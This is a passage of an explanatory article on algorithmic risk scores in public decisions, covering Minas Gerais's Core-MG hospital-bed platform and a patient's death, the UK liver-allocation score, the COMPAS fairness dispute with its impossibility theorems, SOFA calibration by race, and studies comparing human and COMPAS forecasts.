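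### Where the software came from

LAIS, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte in north-eastern Brazil, developed the platform, according to Estado de Minas (2026). The project was originally called Regulação 4.0. In October 2025 the state said the project was still gathering its technical requirements. Seven months later the platform was handling transfers across 853 municipalities, although a judge had ordered the state in May to bring back the old system.

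LAIS had already built a similar platform, RegulaRN, for its own state during the pandemic. RegulaRN ranked Covid-19 patients by a "unified priority score" that combined signs of organ failure with measures of chronic illness and frailty. Organ failure shows how urgently a patient needs help, while chronic illness and frailty suggest how likely the patient is to recover, so the designers had to decide how much one should offset the other.

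The laboratory's researchers also trained machine-learning models on RegulaRN's records. Barreto's doctoral thesis, *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao ecossistema de regulação* (2024), covers both Covid-19 beds and general beds. In a *PLOS ONE* article the same year, Barreto and colleagues used about 47,000 requests for general beds from October 2021 to January 2024. They kept 12 of the 24 available fields and only the cases in which the patient left hospital alive or died, and had several models predict which would happen. The most accurate model was right 87% to 88% of the time.

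Those models predict a patient's risk of death, not how much a bed would help. For example, one patient might have a 60% risk of dying with or without intensive care, while another has a 30% risk without it and 5% with it. Ranking by predicted risk puts the first patient ahead, although intensive care would lower only the second patient's risk. The training data also comes from patients whose outcomes depended partly on how quickly they got a bed, so the models cannot cleanly separate the effects of illness from the effects of waiting.

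Nobody outside the project seems to know which of these tools, if any, Core-MG runs. It may use the unified score, a model like Barreto's, a new point table, or a mixture. None of them appears to have a published test on patients in Minas Gerais.

The state's description of the AI has changed. In October 2025 the health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, said AI would speed up the filtering and matching of data in the search for beds. In March 2026 he said in Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões* that it would help staff sort cases and spot serious ones sooner, and that it "does not replace the doctor". The news service's two June articles on the platform, published after the launch, do not mention AI. They refer to "modern technologies" and to priority indicators, which either a point table or a machine-learning model could produce.

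### The death of Rebeca Molina

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, entered a hospital in the small town of São João Nepomuceno on 2 June 2026, two weeks after the launch, with what doctors thought were gallstones. Her condition worsened quickly and she needed intensive care. Her family went to court to speed up a transfer. After about five days she reached an intensive care unit in Oliveira, about 300 km away, and died within hours. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* reports that the recorded cause was septic shock and that, according to her family, doctors were still investigating whether botulism or another condition had contributed.

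Molina's twin sister, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, a lawyer, blames the score. She told MG1, a Brazilian television news programme, that Molina should have been a 10 but that "the system only accepted her as a 6.8", so patients at 8, or even 6.9, went ahead of her. Furtado also said that the platform would not raise the score as test results worsened, and that the doctors treating her sister could no longer decide how ill she was. *Woman's Death Blamed on Hospital's AI System*, by Wilkins, is the fullest account of these statements in English.

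The state health department denies that Core-MG caused the delay. It says that staff registered Molina immediately and that a transfer depends on distance and on finding a free bed that meets the patient's clinical needs. According to *Brazil*, a summary of the case in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the department also says that the platform did not change the clinical criteria or how beds are found, and that doctors still supervise the process.

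The family and the state agree that she waited for a transfer and that the bed was far away. The score of 6.8 comes from the family alone, and the state's reported replies neither confirm nor dispute it. The claims that the software would not update the score and that an earlier bed would have saved her are also allegations. In these reports, the state cites the need for a compatible bed but does not say whether one was free sooner. IBTimes UK reports that the family is suing over the death, but Gizmodo and Wilkins mention only the court action to force a transfer. All four outlets relied on MG1's reporting, so their agreement does not amount to four separate confirmations.

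SES-MG's *Monitoramento PDR Micro São João Nepomuceno / Bicas* (2024), a monitoring sheet on Molina's local area, appears to list no adult intensive care beds there in late 2023 or early 2024. This supports the state, because if it was still true in June 2026, she would have needed a transfer under any system. But the lack of local beds does not explain why the transfer took five days or show who got the beds that came free elsewhere in the meantime.

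Both accounts could be partly true. A regulating doctor may have reviewed the case and agreed with 6.8, or may have wanted to raise the score but been blocked by the software. Or the score may have been irrelevant because no compatible bed was free, or because hospitals with beds turned her down.

An investigator should be able to use Core-MG's records to tell these possibilities apart. The state says the platform makes requests traceable and records how long each one waits for regulation and how long the receiving hospital takes to consider it. The investigator would need the history of Molina's score, the times when staff entered new test results, and a list of the compatible beds that went to other patients during those five days, with those patients' scores. As of early December 2026, no health authority, medical council or prosecutor appears to have published findings from such an investigation.

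### How a patient can wait without moving

The situation Furtado describes can happen in any queue ranked by score, even when every score is correct. If one suitable bed comes free each day and one new patient with a score above 6.8 arrives each day, the new patient gets the bed every time, and a patient at 6.8 never does, despite always being next in line.

The table shows invented scores for that patient over five days. In the third column, the score stays fixed. In the fourth, it includes an extra 0.2 points for each day the patient has already waited. In the last, staff enter worse test results on day 3 and the software raises the score to 8.5.

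| Day | New arrival's score | Score never changes | Waiting time counts | Score is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.5, gets the bed |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 7.4, gets the bed | |
| 5 | 8.1 | 6.8, still waiting | | |

Updating the score is easier to justify medically, because the patient has become sicker, but it works only if staff repeat the tests, enter the results and have software that accepts them. Points for waiting protect people whose condition nobody has rechecked, but they can also take a bed from someone who is more seriously ill. On day 4 the difference between the two patients is only 0.1, so the harm is small. With two points a day instead of 0.2, the waiting patient would have overtaken a newcomer with a score of 7.2 on the second day and would soon be ahead of almost anyone. Either rule leaves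 the newcomer waiting, because there is only one bed.

The wait can be long even when arrivals are less regular. If there is an 80% chance each day that a higher-scoring patient arrives, the patient at 6.8 gets a bed after five days on average. If the chance is 90%, the average is ten days. The formula is 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the daily chance. A five-day wait can therefore result from a shortage of beds and a score slightly below other patients' scores, even if the software works correctly. It can also result from a wrong score, and the length of the wait alone is not enough to identify the cause.

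Core-MG records waiting times, but it is unclear whether they affect priority. The state's list of what regulating doctors consider does not include them. If waiting time doesn't count, a patient's priority can change only if the score is updated, and Furtado says the system would not update it.

### The state's first-month results

One month after the launch, the state reported that deaths had fallen 36% from the same period a year earlier and that hospitals were submitting far more requests. A few days later, Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública* added a figure for time spent in the queue.

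| Measure | SUSfácil | Core-MG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day, first days | 2,562 | 3,013 | +17.6% |
| Regulated admissions per day, first days | 1,929 | 2,047 | +6.1% |
| Requests per day, first month | about 2,500 | about 4,500 | +80% |
| Average time in the regulation queue | 2 h 45 min | 1 h 30 min | −45% |
| Deaths | not given | not given | −36% |

The state presents these numbers as evidence that the new system is more efficient. The fall in deaths would be remarkable if the software had caused it, but the state has not said whether it counted deaths among people waiting for a bed, everyone with a request in the system, or patients already transferred. A count of people who died while waiting would leave out Molina, who died after she reached intensive care, even though her family blames the wait.

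Without the underlying numbers, readers also cannot tell how much of the change could be chance. A 36% fall could mean a drop from 25 deaths to 16, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily produce, or from 500 to 320, which would need an explanation. At the July hearing, almost two weeks after the state announced the improvement, prosecutors said they could not see how many patients had died while waiting for a hospital place.

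Even a real fall in deaths could have several causes. The flu season may have been milder than the year before. The state planned to hire more regulating doctors along with the new software, and it moved their work to one centre. At the hearing, Lopes said the number of intensive care beds had risen by 30% in recent years. The public ambulance service has covered every municipality in the state since December 2025. More doctors or more beds could have reduced deaths even if the state had kept the old software.

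Some patients may also be missing from the count. Juiz de Fora, a large city that takes patients from the surrounding region, sued the state over the change of system. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports that, according to the city, more than 700 people reached its health services by a route outside the channel it normally monitors. If any of them had no request in Core-MG, their deaths might not appear in Core-MG's figures.

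The rise in requests is also hard to interpret, because the baseline is uncertain. Agência Minas' *Central que salva vidas* reported more than 1.3 million requests for admission in 2023, or about 3,560 a day, well above the 2,500 a day that the state now gives for the old system. Either demand fell by almost a third before the launch, which seems unlikely, or the two figures measure different things. 4,500 requests a day is about 26% more than the 2023 average.

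Changes in how hospitals register cases may help explain the 80% rise in bed requests in Minas Gerais within a month, since the need for beds presumably did not grow that fast. Hospitals may have started registering cases they used to arrange by telephone, or entering milder ones. Some patients may have been registered twice during the move from the old platform. More complete records would be useful, but they make it harder to compare the months before and after the launch. In the first days, requests rose by 451 a day and admissions by only 118, and the admissions included patients carried over from SUSfácil.

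Those extra requests could also account for much of the shorter average wait. If 2,500 requests a day still took 2 hours 45 minutes on average and the other 2,000 took no time at all, the overall average would be about 1 hour 32 minutes, almost exactly what the state reports. No request takes zero minutes, so some of the improvement is probably real, provided the state measured both periods the same way. But the average may include only the time before a regulating doctor makes a decision, not the time spent looking for a bed and waiting for a hospital to accept the patient.

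It also reveals very little about intensive care. Hospitals made 79,143 requests for intensive care beds in 2023, only about one request in 16, so waits for those patients could get considerably longer while the average for everyone went down. Something like this may have happened in the south-west of the state. In August 2026 Folha da Manhã, a newspaper in Passos, asked four local governments how the platform was working. They said that communication with the state centre had improved, but that gravely ill patients, orthopaedic patients and people who needed more complex care were still waiting a long time.

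The State Health Council, which helps set health policy and monitors how the state carries it out, had wanted to introduce Core-MG gradually, starting in regions with less demand, to make the transition safe. The health department instead switched the whole state at once, which left no regions for comparison. With a gradual launch, some regions would have used Core-MG for a few months while others kept SUSfácil, during the same flu season and under the same state policies. If deaths had then fallen faster in the Core-MG regions, the state would have had much better evidence that the platform was responsible.

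## When a score predicts the wrong thing or errs more for one group

A score can mislead officials even when the software works as designed and staff enter the data correctly. Its developers may have built it to predict the wrong thing, such as arrests when the parole board wants to know about crimes. It may also be wrong more often about one group than another. Critics tend to call both faults bias, but they have different causes, and a better formula fixes only some of them.

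### Arrest in place of crime

Nobody records every crime, so developers of parole scores have to predict something the state does record, such as an arrest, a conviction or a return to prison. The recorded event is a proxy, a measurable outcome that a score predicts in place of the one the decision is about.

Arrest records miss many crimes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many of the people whom developers count as not reoffending may have committed new crimes without being arrested.

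Police often catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others, which can distort how the scores rank people. If the share were the same everywhere, the scores would be too low but would still rank people in roughly the right order. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but that police arrest more Black people for it because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily.

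In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 released prisoners each include 40 people who go back to using drugs. Police arrest half of the users in the first group's neighbourhood and a quarter of those in the second's. A tool trained on these arrests would give the first group an average risk of 20% and the second 10%, although both groups used drugs at the same rate. The tool would also pass a calibration test, because its forecasts would match the arrest rates. More arrest data of the same kind would make the developers more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

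The distortion is probably smaller for violent crime, since police solve a larger share of it. That is a reason to forecast violence separately, as PATTERN and COMPAS do. But violent crime is rarer, so predictions of it are more often false alarms. In Broward County, Florida, only about 20% of COMPAS's predictions of violent reoffending came true within two years, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

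### Cost in place of illness

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known medical example, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need, since sicker people usually cost more and insurers already have the bills.

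But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm treated this lower spending as a sign of better health. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

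The algorithm could have predicted costs perfectly and still done this. The remedy was to predict illness instead.

### Five years in place of a lifetime

In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, started offering many donated livers to patients through a national ranking. According to the agency's page on the *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme aims to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient. The score is the patient's expected survival over five years with a transplant minus their expected survival over the same period without one. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

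The aim is to gain years of life, but the score counts only the first five. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the developers chose that period because they had only five years of follow-up data.

The effect appears clearly in scores that researchers modelled in 2024 for 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Liver disease was about equally severe in the two age groups.

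| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant, counting five years at most | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The formula gives no patient credit for more than five years (1,826 days) of life after a transplant. A 30-year-old who would live another 35 years with a new liver therefore gets about the same credit as a 65-year-old who would live another 12. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so this half of the calculation hardly distinguishes between patients. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the ranking therefore depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant, and the formula predicts that older patients will die sooner.

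That expectation may well be right, and a patient with nine months to live has a strong claim to the next liver. But that claim is based on urgency, and the agency had promised a score based on benefit.

Counting more years would not necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had transplants with people who did not, over a longer period. The gain in survival was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those over 70. This method also stops counting after a fixed period, so it probably still understates the gain for young patients. Even so, a 60-year-old patient may lose less from a longer horizon than the Edinburgh figures suggest.

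In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned that the five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The dispute became public in 2023, when Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that no patient under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 by other routes. Trivedi's claim was therefore too strong, but younger patients were still at a disadvantage. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, first reported by the BBC, in which younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

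The score also wrongly predicted that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one with cancer would live longer on the waiting list. Patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had fitted one formula to patients with cancer and another to everyone else, and each may have looked sensible on its own. Researchers found the mistake only when they put the same simulated patients through both formulas.

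The agency has since changed the score several times. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) records that statisticians refitted the formulas in October 2022 and, in May 2023, stopped counting whether the patient was in hospital. Neither change lifted the cap. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) shows that seven patient organisations were still asking for it to be lifted in April 2025.

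A wider review followed. Among other changes, its draft recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and that the score measure need, including quality of life if someone can develop a good way to measure it. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, lists these recommendations in *NLOS*, its response to the draft. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and its recommendations would move to implementation.

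The number of lives the present score has saved is hard to estimate. In the years before 2018, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system has saved more lives than the old one, but they suspect that national sharing of livers, which began at the same time, accounts for some of the improvement.

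### Outcomes that nobody sees

Developers can train a score only on recorded outcomes, and the decisions it is meant to improve determine which outcomes get recorded. Narayanan and colleagues describe a case from a few decades ago, when a model for pneumonia patients rated people with asthma as less likely to develop complications. The pattern was real, because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide who could do without intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that made those patients look safe. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

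The liver score has a similar gap. Once a patient gets a transplant, nobody can find out how long he would have lived without it. Statisticians have to estimate this from patients who stayed on the waiting list, who may differ from transplant recipients in ways the records do not show.

For parole, the missing outcomes are those of people the board kept in prison. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records. The board interviews them and releases the 20 who have a job and a home waiting, and four of the 20 reoffend. A formula fitted to those releases will give everyone with that record a risk of 20%, including the other 80, whose real risk might be 50%. But if a board refuses people mainly because their crimes were notorious, it may be keeping the safest prisoners inside, and then the formula will overestimate their risk. Developers cannot tell from the records of released prisoners which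 of these errors has happened.

In Louisiana the gap is smaller, because many prisoners whom the parole board never sees still leave on good time. But they leave at an older age than they would have on parole. If a man with a moderate TIGER score goes home at 70 and stays out of trouble, that is weak evidence about what he would have done at 65. Since August 2024 there have also been no new cases like Alonzo Allen's, in which a moderate-risk prisoner got parole and the public could see the outcome. Researchers would need such cases to check whether the cut-off is in the right place. The state could create some by giving hearings to a small, randomly chosen share of the people it now bars.

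### The COMPAS dispute

Even with a better proxy, a score's errors could fall more heavily on one group. This problem became widely known in 2016, when ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, the commercial tool that New York and California also use. Courts in Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4 as higher risk. Its reporters searched public records for new arrests within two years of the scoring.

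| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 23% of white defendants who were not rearrested. Errors in the other direction also favoured white defendants, since COMPAS had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

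Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded by using the same kind of data to calculate how often flagged defendants were rearrested. The rates were similar, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica's article checked each score separately and found the scores about equally well calibrated, meaning that a 7 carried a similar risk whatever the defendant's race.

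The two sides divided the number of falsely flagged Black defendants, 805, by different totals. ProPublica used the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, while Northpointe's measure uses the 2,174 who were flagged. A judge needs to know how often people with a given score reoffend, which is Northpointe's question. In its reply to the company, ProPublica argued from the position of defendants who will not reoffend and want to know how likely the tool is to flag them anyway.

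The analysis contained a fairly serious data error that barely changed the false-positive rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters' data set included too many reoffenders, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error also inflated the share of flagged defendants who reoffended.

Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that the odds of a false flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

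### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness leads to ProPublica's kind of unfairness whenever two groups reoffend at different rates. The argument needs four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
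- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, p × N reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the total number of flags is TPR × p × N ÷ PPV. The remaining share, 1 − PPV, are false. Dividing the false flags by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p) × N, gives

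FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups of 100 people. In both groups, it catches 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are correct. The only difference is that 50 people in group A reoffend, compared with 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Correct flags (60% of reoffenders) | 30 | 18 |
| All flags (correct flags ÷ 60%) | 50 | 30 |
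| False flags | 20 | 12 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False-positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 12 ÷ 70 = 17% |

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a false flag as a law-abiding member of group B. This can happen even when the tool has no data on anyone's group. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more flags, and a fixed share of those flags is false. Group A therefore has more false flags spread among fewer law-abiding members.

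The Broward figures show the same pattern. In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Using the white base rate with the PPV and TPR for Black defendants, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

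The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated score, each group's overall average equals its base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, then the right-hand side is the same, and so p has to be the same too. With x at 60% and y at 40%, for example, the equation holds for a group in which half the people reoffend. In a group where 30% reoffend, those averages would produce an overall score of 46%, and the tool would be badly calibrated. The only way out is a tool that gives every reoffender 100% and everyone else zero. The conflict shrinks as base rates get closer, but it does not disappear until they meet.

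### Choosing which error to equalise

Developers can still decide which kind of inequality to accept. They could keep flags equally reliable for both races and equalize the false-positive rates, but by Chouldechova's estimate COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. They could also set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which Chouldechova thinks may sometimes be the best choice. This reduces accuracy less, but two people with the same predicted risk then get different treatment because of their race, which many people would call discrimination.

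The harm from unequal false-positive rates depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone above the cut-off gets a longer penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. With the Broward rates and an extra penalty of two years, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would lose about five months more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score instead leads to drug treatment or job training, people wrongly flagged as high-risk get help they did not strictly need, and the same gap is much less worrying.

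The base rates may also be misleading, because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and ProPublica's table wrongly counts some people as correct or false flags. The mathematics would still hold for arrests, but equal calibration would be a weaker defence, because it would show only that the tool predicts arrests equally well for both groups.

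### SOFA and Black patients

The intensive-care score SOFA, by contrast, is not equally calibrated for Black and white patients. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive-care patients in the United States and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with equivalent scores. Pandemic triage rules that use SOFA to rank patients by their chance of survival would therefore have ranked Black patients too low. For instance, if a Black patient who scores 12 has the same chance of survival as a white patient who scores 11, hospitals following the Ontario protocol would refuse the Black patient a bed but consider the white patient for one.

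*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a similar finding from a study of 166,751 patients, in which SOFA and two other severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

Smaller studies from the Covid-19 pandemic are harder to interpret. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system, Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or higher. This does not show that the score was wrong, because they may have been sicker when they arrived. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients in another health system, but no significant difference in deaths. This is consistent with SOFA overstating Black patients' risk, but a single health system may have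 too few deaths to reveal a real difference.

The kidney item may be part of the cause. SOFA gives points for high creatinine whether the level rose this week or has been high for years, so it can score a patient with stable chronic kidney disease as if their kidneys had just failed. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans.

No theorem rules out correcting this kind of error. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a 2025 study, tested one correction by adding the patient's age to the score. The table gives its results for patients whose records the researchers had not used to build the new score.

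| Patients | Actual deaths | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

SOFA alone predicted almost the same death rate for all three groups, although their actual rates were far apart. Adding age helped a little for Black patients and more for Hispanic patients, but the new score still overestimated the risk of death for both. It would also move older patients down the ranking, which would raise another complaint about fairness.

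The harm also depends on whether high scores are ranked first or last. If the next bed goes to the patient in most danger, a score that exaggerated Black patients' risk would move them up the list.

### What this means for TIGER

Louisiana's TIGER is open to both objections. It uses work history and marijuana-related convictions, and Stevenson told ProPublica that both inputs carry earlier inequality into the score. People who grow up in poor areas have fewer chances to build a steady work record. Using that record to decide parole, she said, suggests that poor people should be less eligible than wealthier ones.

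If a tool counts unemployment as a risk factor, a man could be denied parole because he had few chances to work. This is so even if, as a defender of the tool could argue, unemployment makes reoffending more likely and leaving it out would make the forecasts worse.

Drug convictions are more troublesome, because policing can affect both the inputs to a score and the outcome it predicts. The invented formula from the section on parole scores gave a 40% risk to a man with four convictions, a first arrest at 20 and one revoked parole. Another man who used the same drugs just as often, but in a suburb with few patrols, might have one conviction, a first arrest at 26 and no time on parole. The same formula would give him 13%. If both men return to their old neighbourhoods and habits, the first is again more likely to be caught, and his return to prison will seem to confirm the score.

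Dropping marijuana convictions from the inputs would not solve this. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people who worry about fairness focus too much on a score's inputs and too little on what it predicts, and that removing sensitive inputs usually achieves little. As long as the formula predicts returns to prison, it will use other facts that go along with heavy policing, such as a young age at first arrest.

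The impossibility result applies here too. If Black prisoners in Louisiana return to prison more often than white prisoners, for whatever reason, then a TIGER cut-off whose flags are equally reliable for both races will generally bar from parole a larger share of the Black prisoners who would have stayed out than of the white prisoners who would have. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prisoners, about twice their share of its population, so this could affect thousands of people. To measure this disparity, the state would need to publish the same four counts as ProPublica's Broward table for TIGER's bands, separately by race. The Landry administration did not respond when reporters asked about possible racial bias in its use of the scores.

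### Whether a score is easier to correct than a person

Supporters of scores can fairly reply that much of this also applies to human judgment. A parole board member who reads a file sees the same drug convictions and gaps in employment, and may give them even more weight. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to people too. A board that judged risk well, and equally well for both races, would still make unequal errors if the base rates differed. Chouldechova's paper is often cited against risk scores, but it ends by warning against giving them up because of bad headlines.

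Human bias is also harder to see. ProPublica could test COMPAS because the sheriff's office had a score for each of 18,610 people and Florida's open-records laws required it to release them. Nobody could run the same test on a judge's private impressions. Once researchers find a fault in a formula, its owner can refit the formula, and the correction applies to every later case. NHS Blood and Transplant made such a correction for liver patients with cancer.

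But the same uniformity meant that the original mistake, treating cancer as if it prolonged life, affected every cancer patient on the national list. Under the older regional system, the transplant centres would probably not all have made that mistake at the same time.

To correct a score, somebody also needs the data, the authority and the will to act. Minas Gerais has apparently not published Core-MG's formula, so outsiders cannot check it. Doctors and patients in the UK could examine the liver score, but PSC Support complained in September 2025 that adjustments to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after the responsible committees agreed on them. It asked for a redesigned scheme with enough resources, including suitable computer systems, to make agreed changes quickly.

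A legal duty to audit helps, but the law has to specify what auditors should compare. The First Step Act requires the US attorney general to review PATTERN every year and publish the results. The review must look for unwarranted differences in reoffending among prisoners with the same classification, including differences between demographic groups, which is the test Northpointe uses. A version of PATTERN could pass this test every year while wrongly placing Black prisoners who don't reoffend in the higher risk levels at twice the rate of white prisoners who don't. Auditors would discover this only if they also calculated false-positive rates.

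## Are the scores more accurate than the people they replace?

A score that is wrong about one prisoner in five may still be more accurate than the parole board it replaces. To find out, researchers need to test both on the same cases against the same outcome.

It is hard to compare the accuracy of scores and officials. A parole board may refuse to release a prisoner because it thinks his crime deserves more punishment, and it would be unfair to count that refusal as a bad forecast. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people only for forecasts, but this takes those people out of their normal work. Others study real decisions and estimate how much releasing different people would have reduced arrests or imprisonment, but they cannot always tell what the officials were trying to achieve.

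### How AUC measures a ranking

When an outcome is rare, a forecaster who always answers "no" is right most of the time, so many researchers report the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of reoffenders a tool correctly flags against the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, at every cut-off score. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend.

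Suppose seven people leave prison. Three of them reoffend, and their scores were 70%, 50% and 30%. The other four had scores of 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. There are 12 ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender.

| Reoffender's score | Non-reoffenders with lower scores | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 4 of 4 |
| 50% | 40%, 20%, 10% | 3 of 4 |
| 30% | 20%, 10% | 2 of 4 |
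| Total | | 9 of 12 |

The AUC is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven scores would leave it at 0.75, although the average score would then be 20% in a group where 43% reoffended. A hospital that assigns beds from a ranked list mainly needs the right order, but Louisiana's rule also depends on how high each score is.

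### Volunteers against COMPAS

The best-known comparison made the COMPAS software look bad. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to predict whether defendants from Broward County would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from a set of 1,000. The descriptions gave seven facts, including sex, age and criminal record, whereas COMPAS uses 137.

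Individual volunteers were right about 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%. Pooling the volunteers' answers about each defendant raised their accuracy to 67%, which is not statistically different from COMPAS's. The AUCs were also nearly identical, at 0.71 for the pooled answers and 0.70 for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did equally well.

The crowd and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Given their accuracy rates, this implies that both were wrong about roughly 185 of the 1,000. Those errors may be hard to avoid with this kind of information.

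Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The volunteers learned after every answer whether they were right. They saw only a few facts, all useful, and about half of the defendants reoffended, so the volunteers did not have to adjust for a rare outcome. Parole boards and judges rarely work under these conditions, and many never find out what happened to the people whose cases they decided.

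The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of records, and told only some of the participants how they were doing. The table shows the share of correct forecasts for the Broward defendants. The last column shows the share that would be correct if every answer were "no".

| Outcome | Share rearrested | Volunteers with feedback | Volunteers without feedback | COMPAS | Always "no" |
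|---|---|---|---|---|---|
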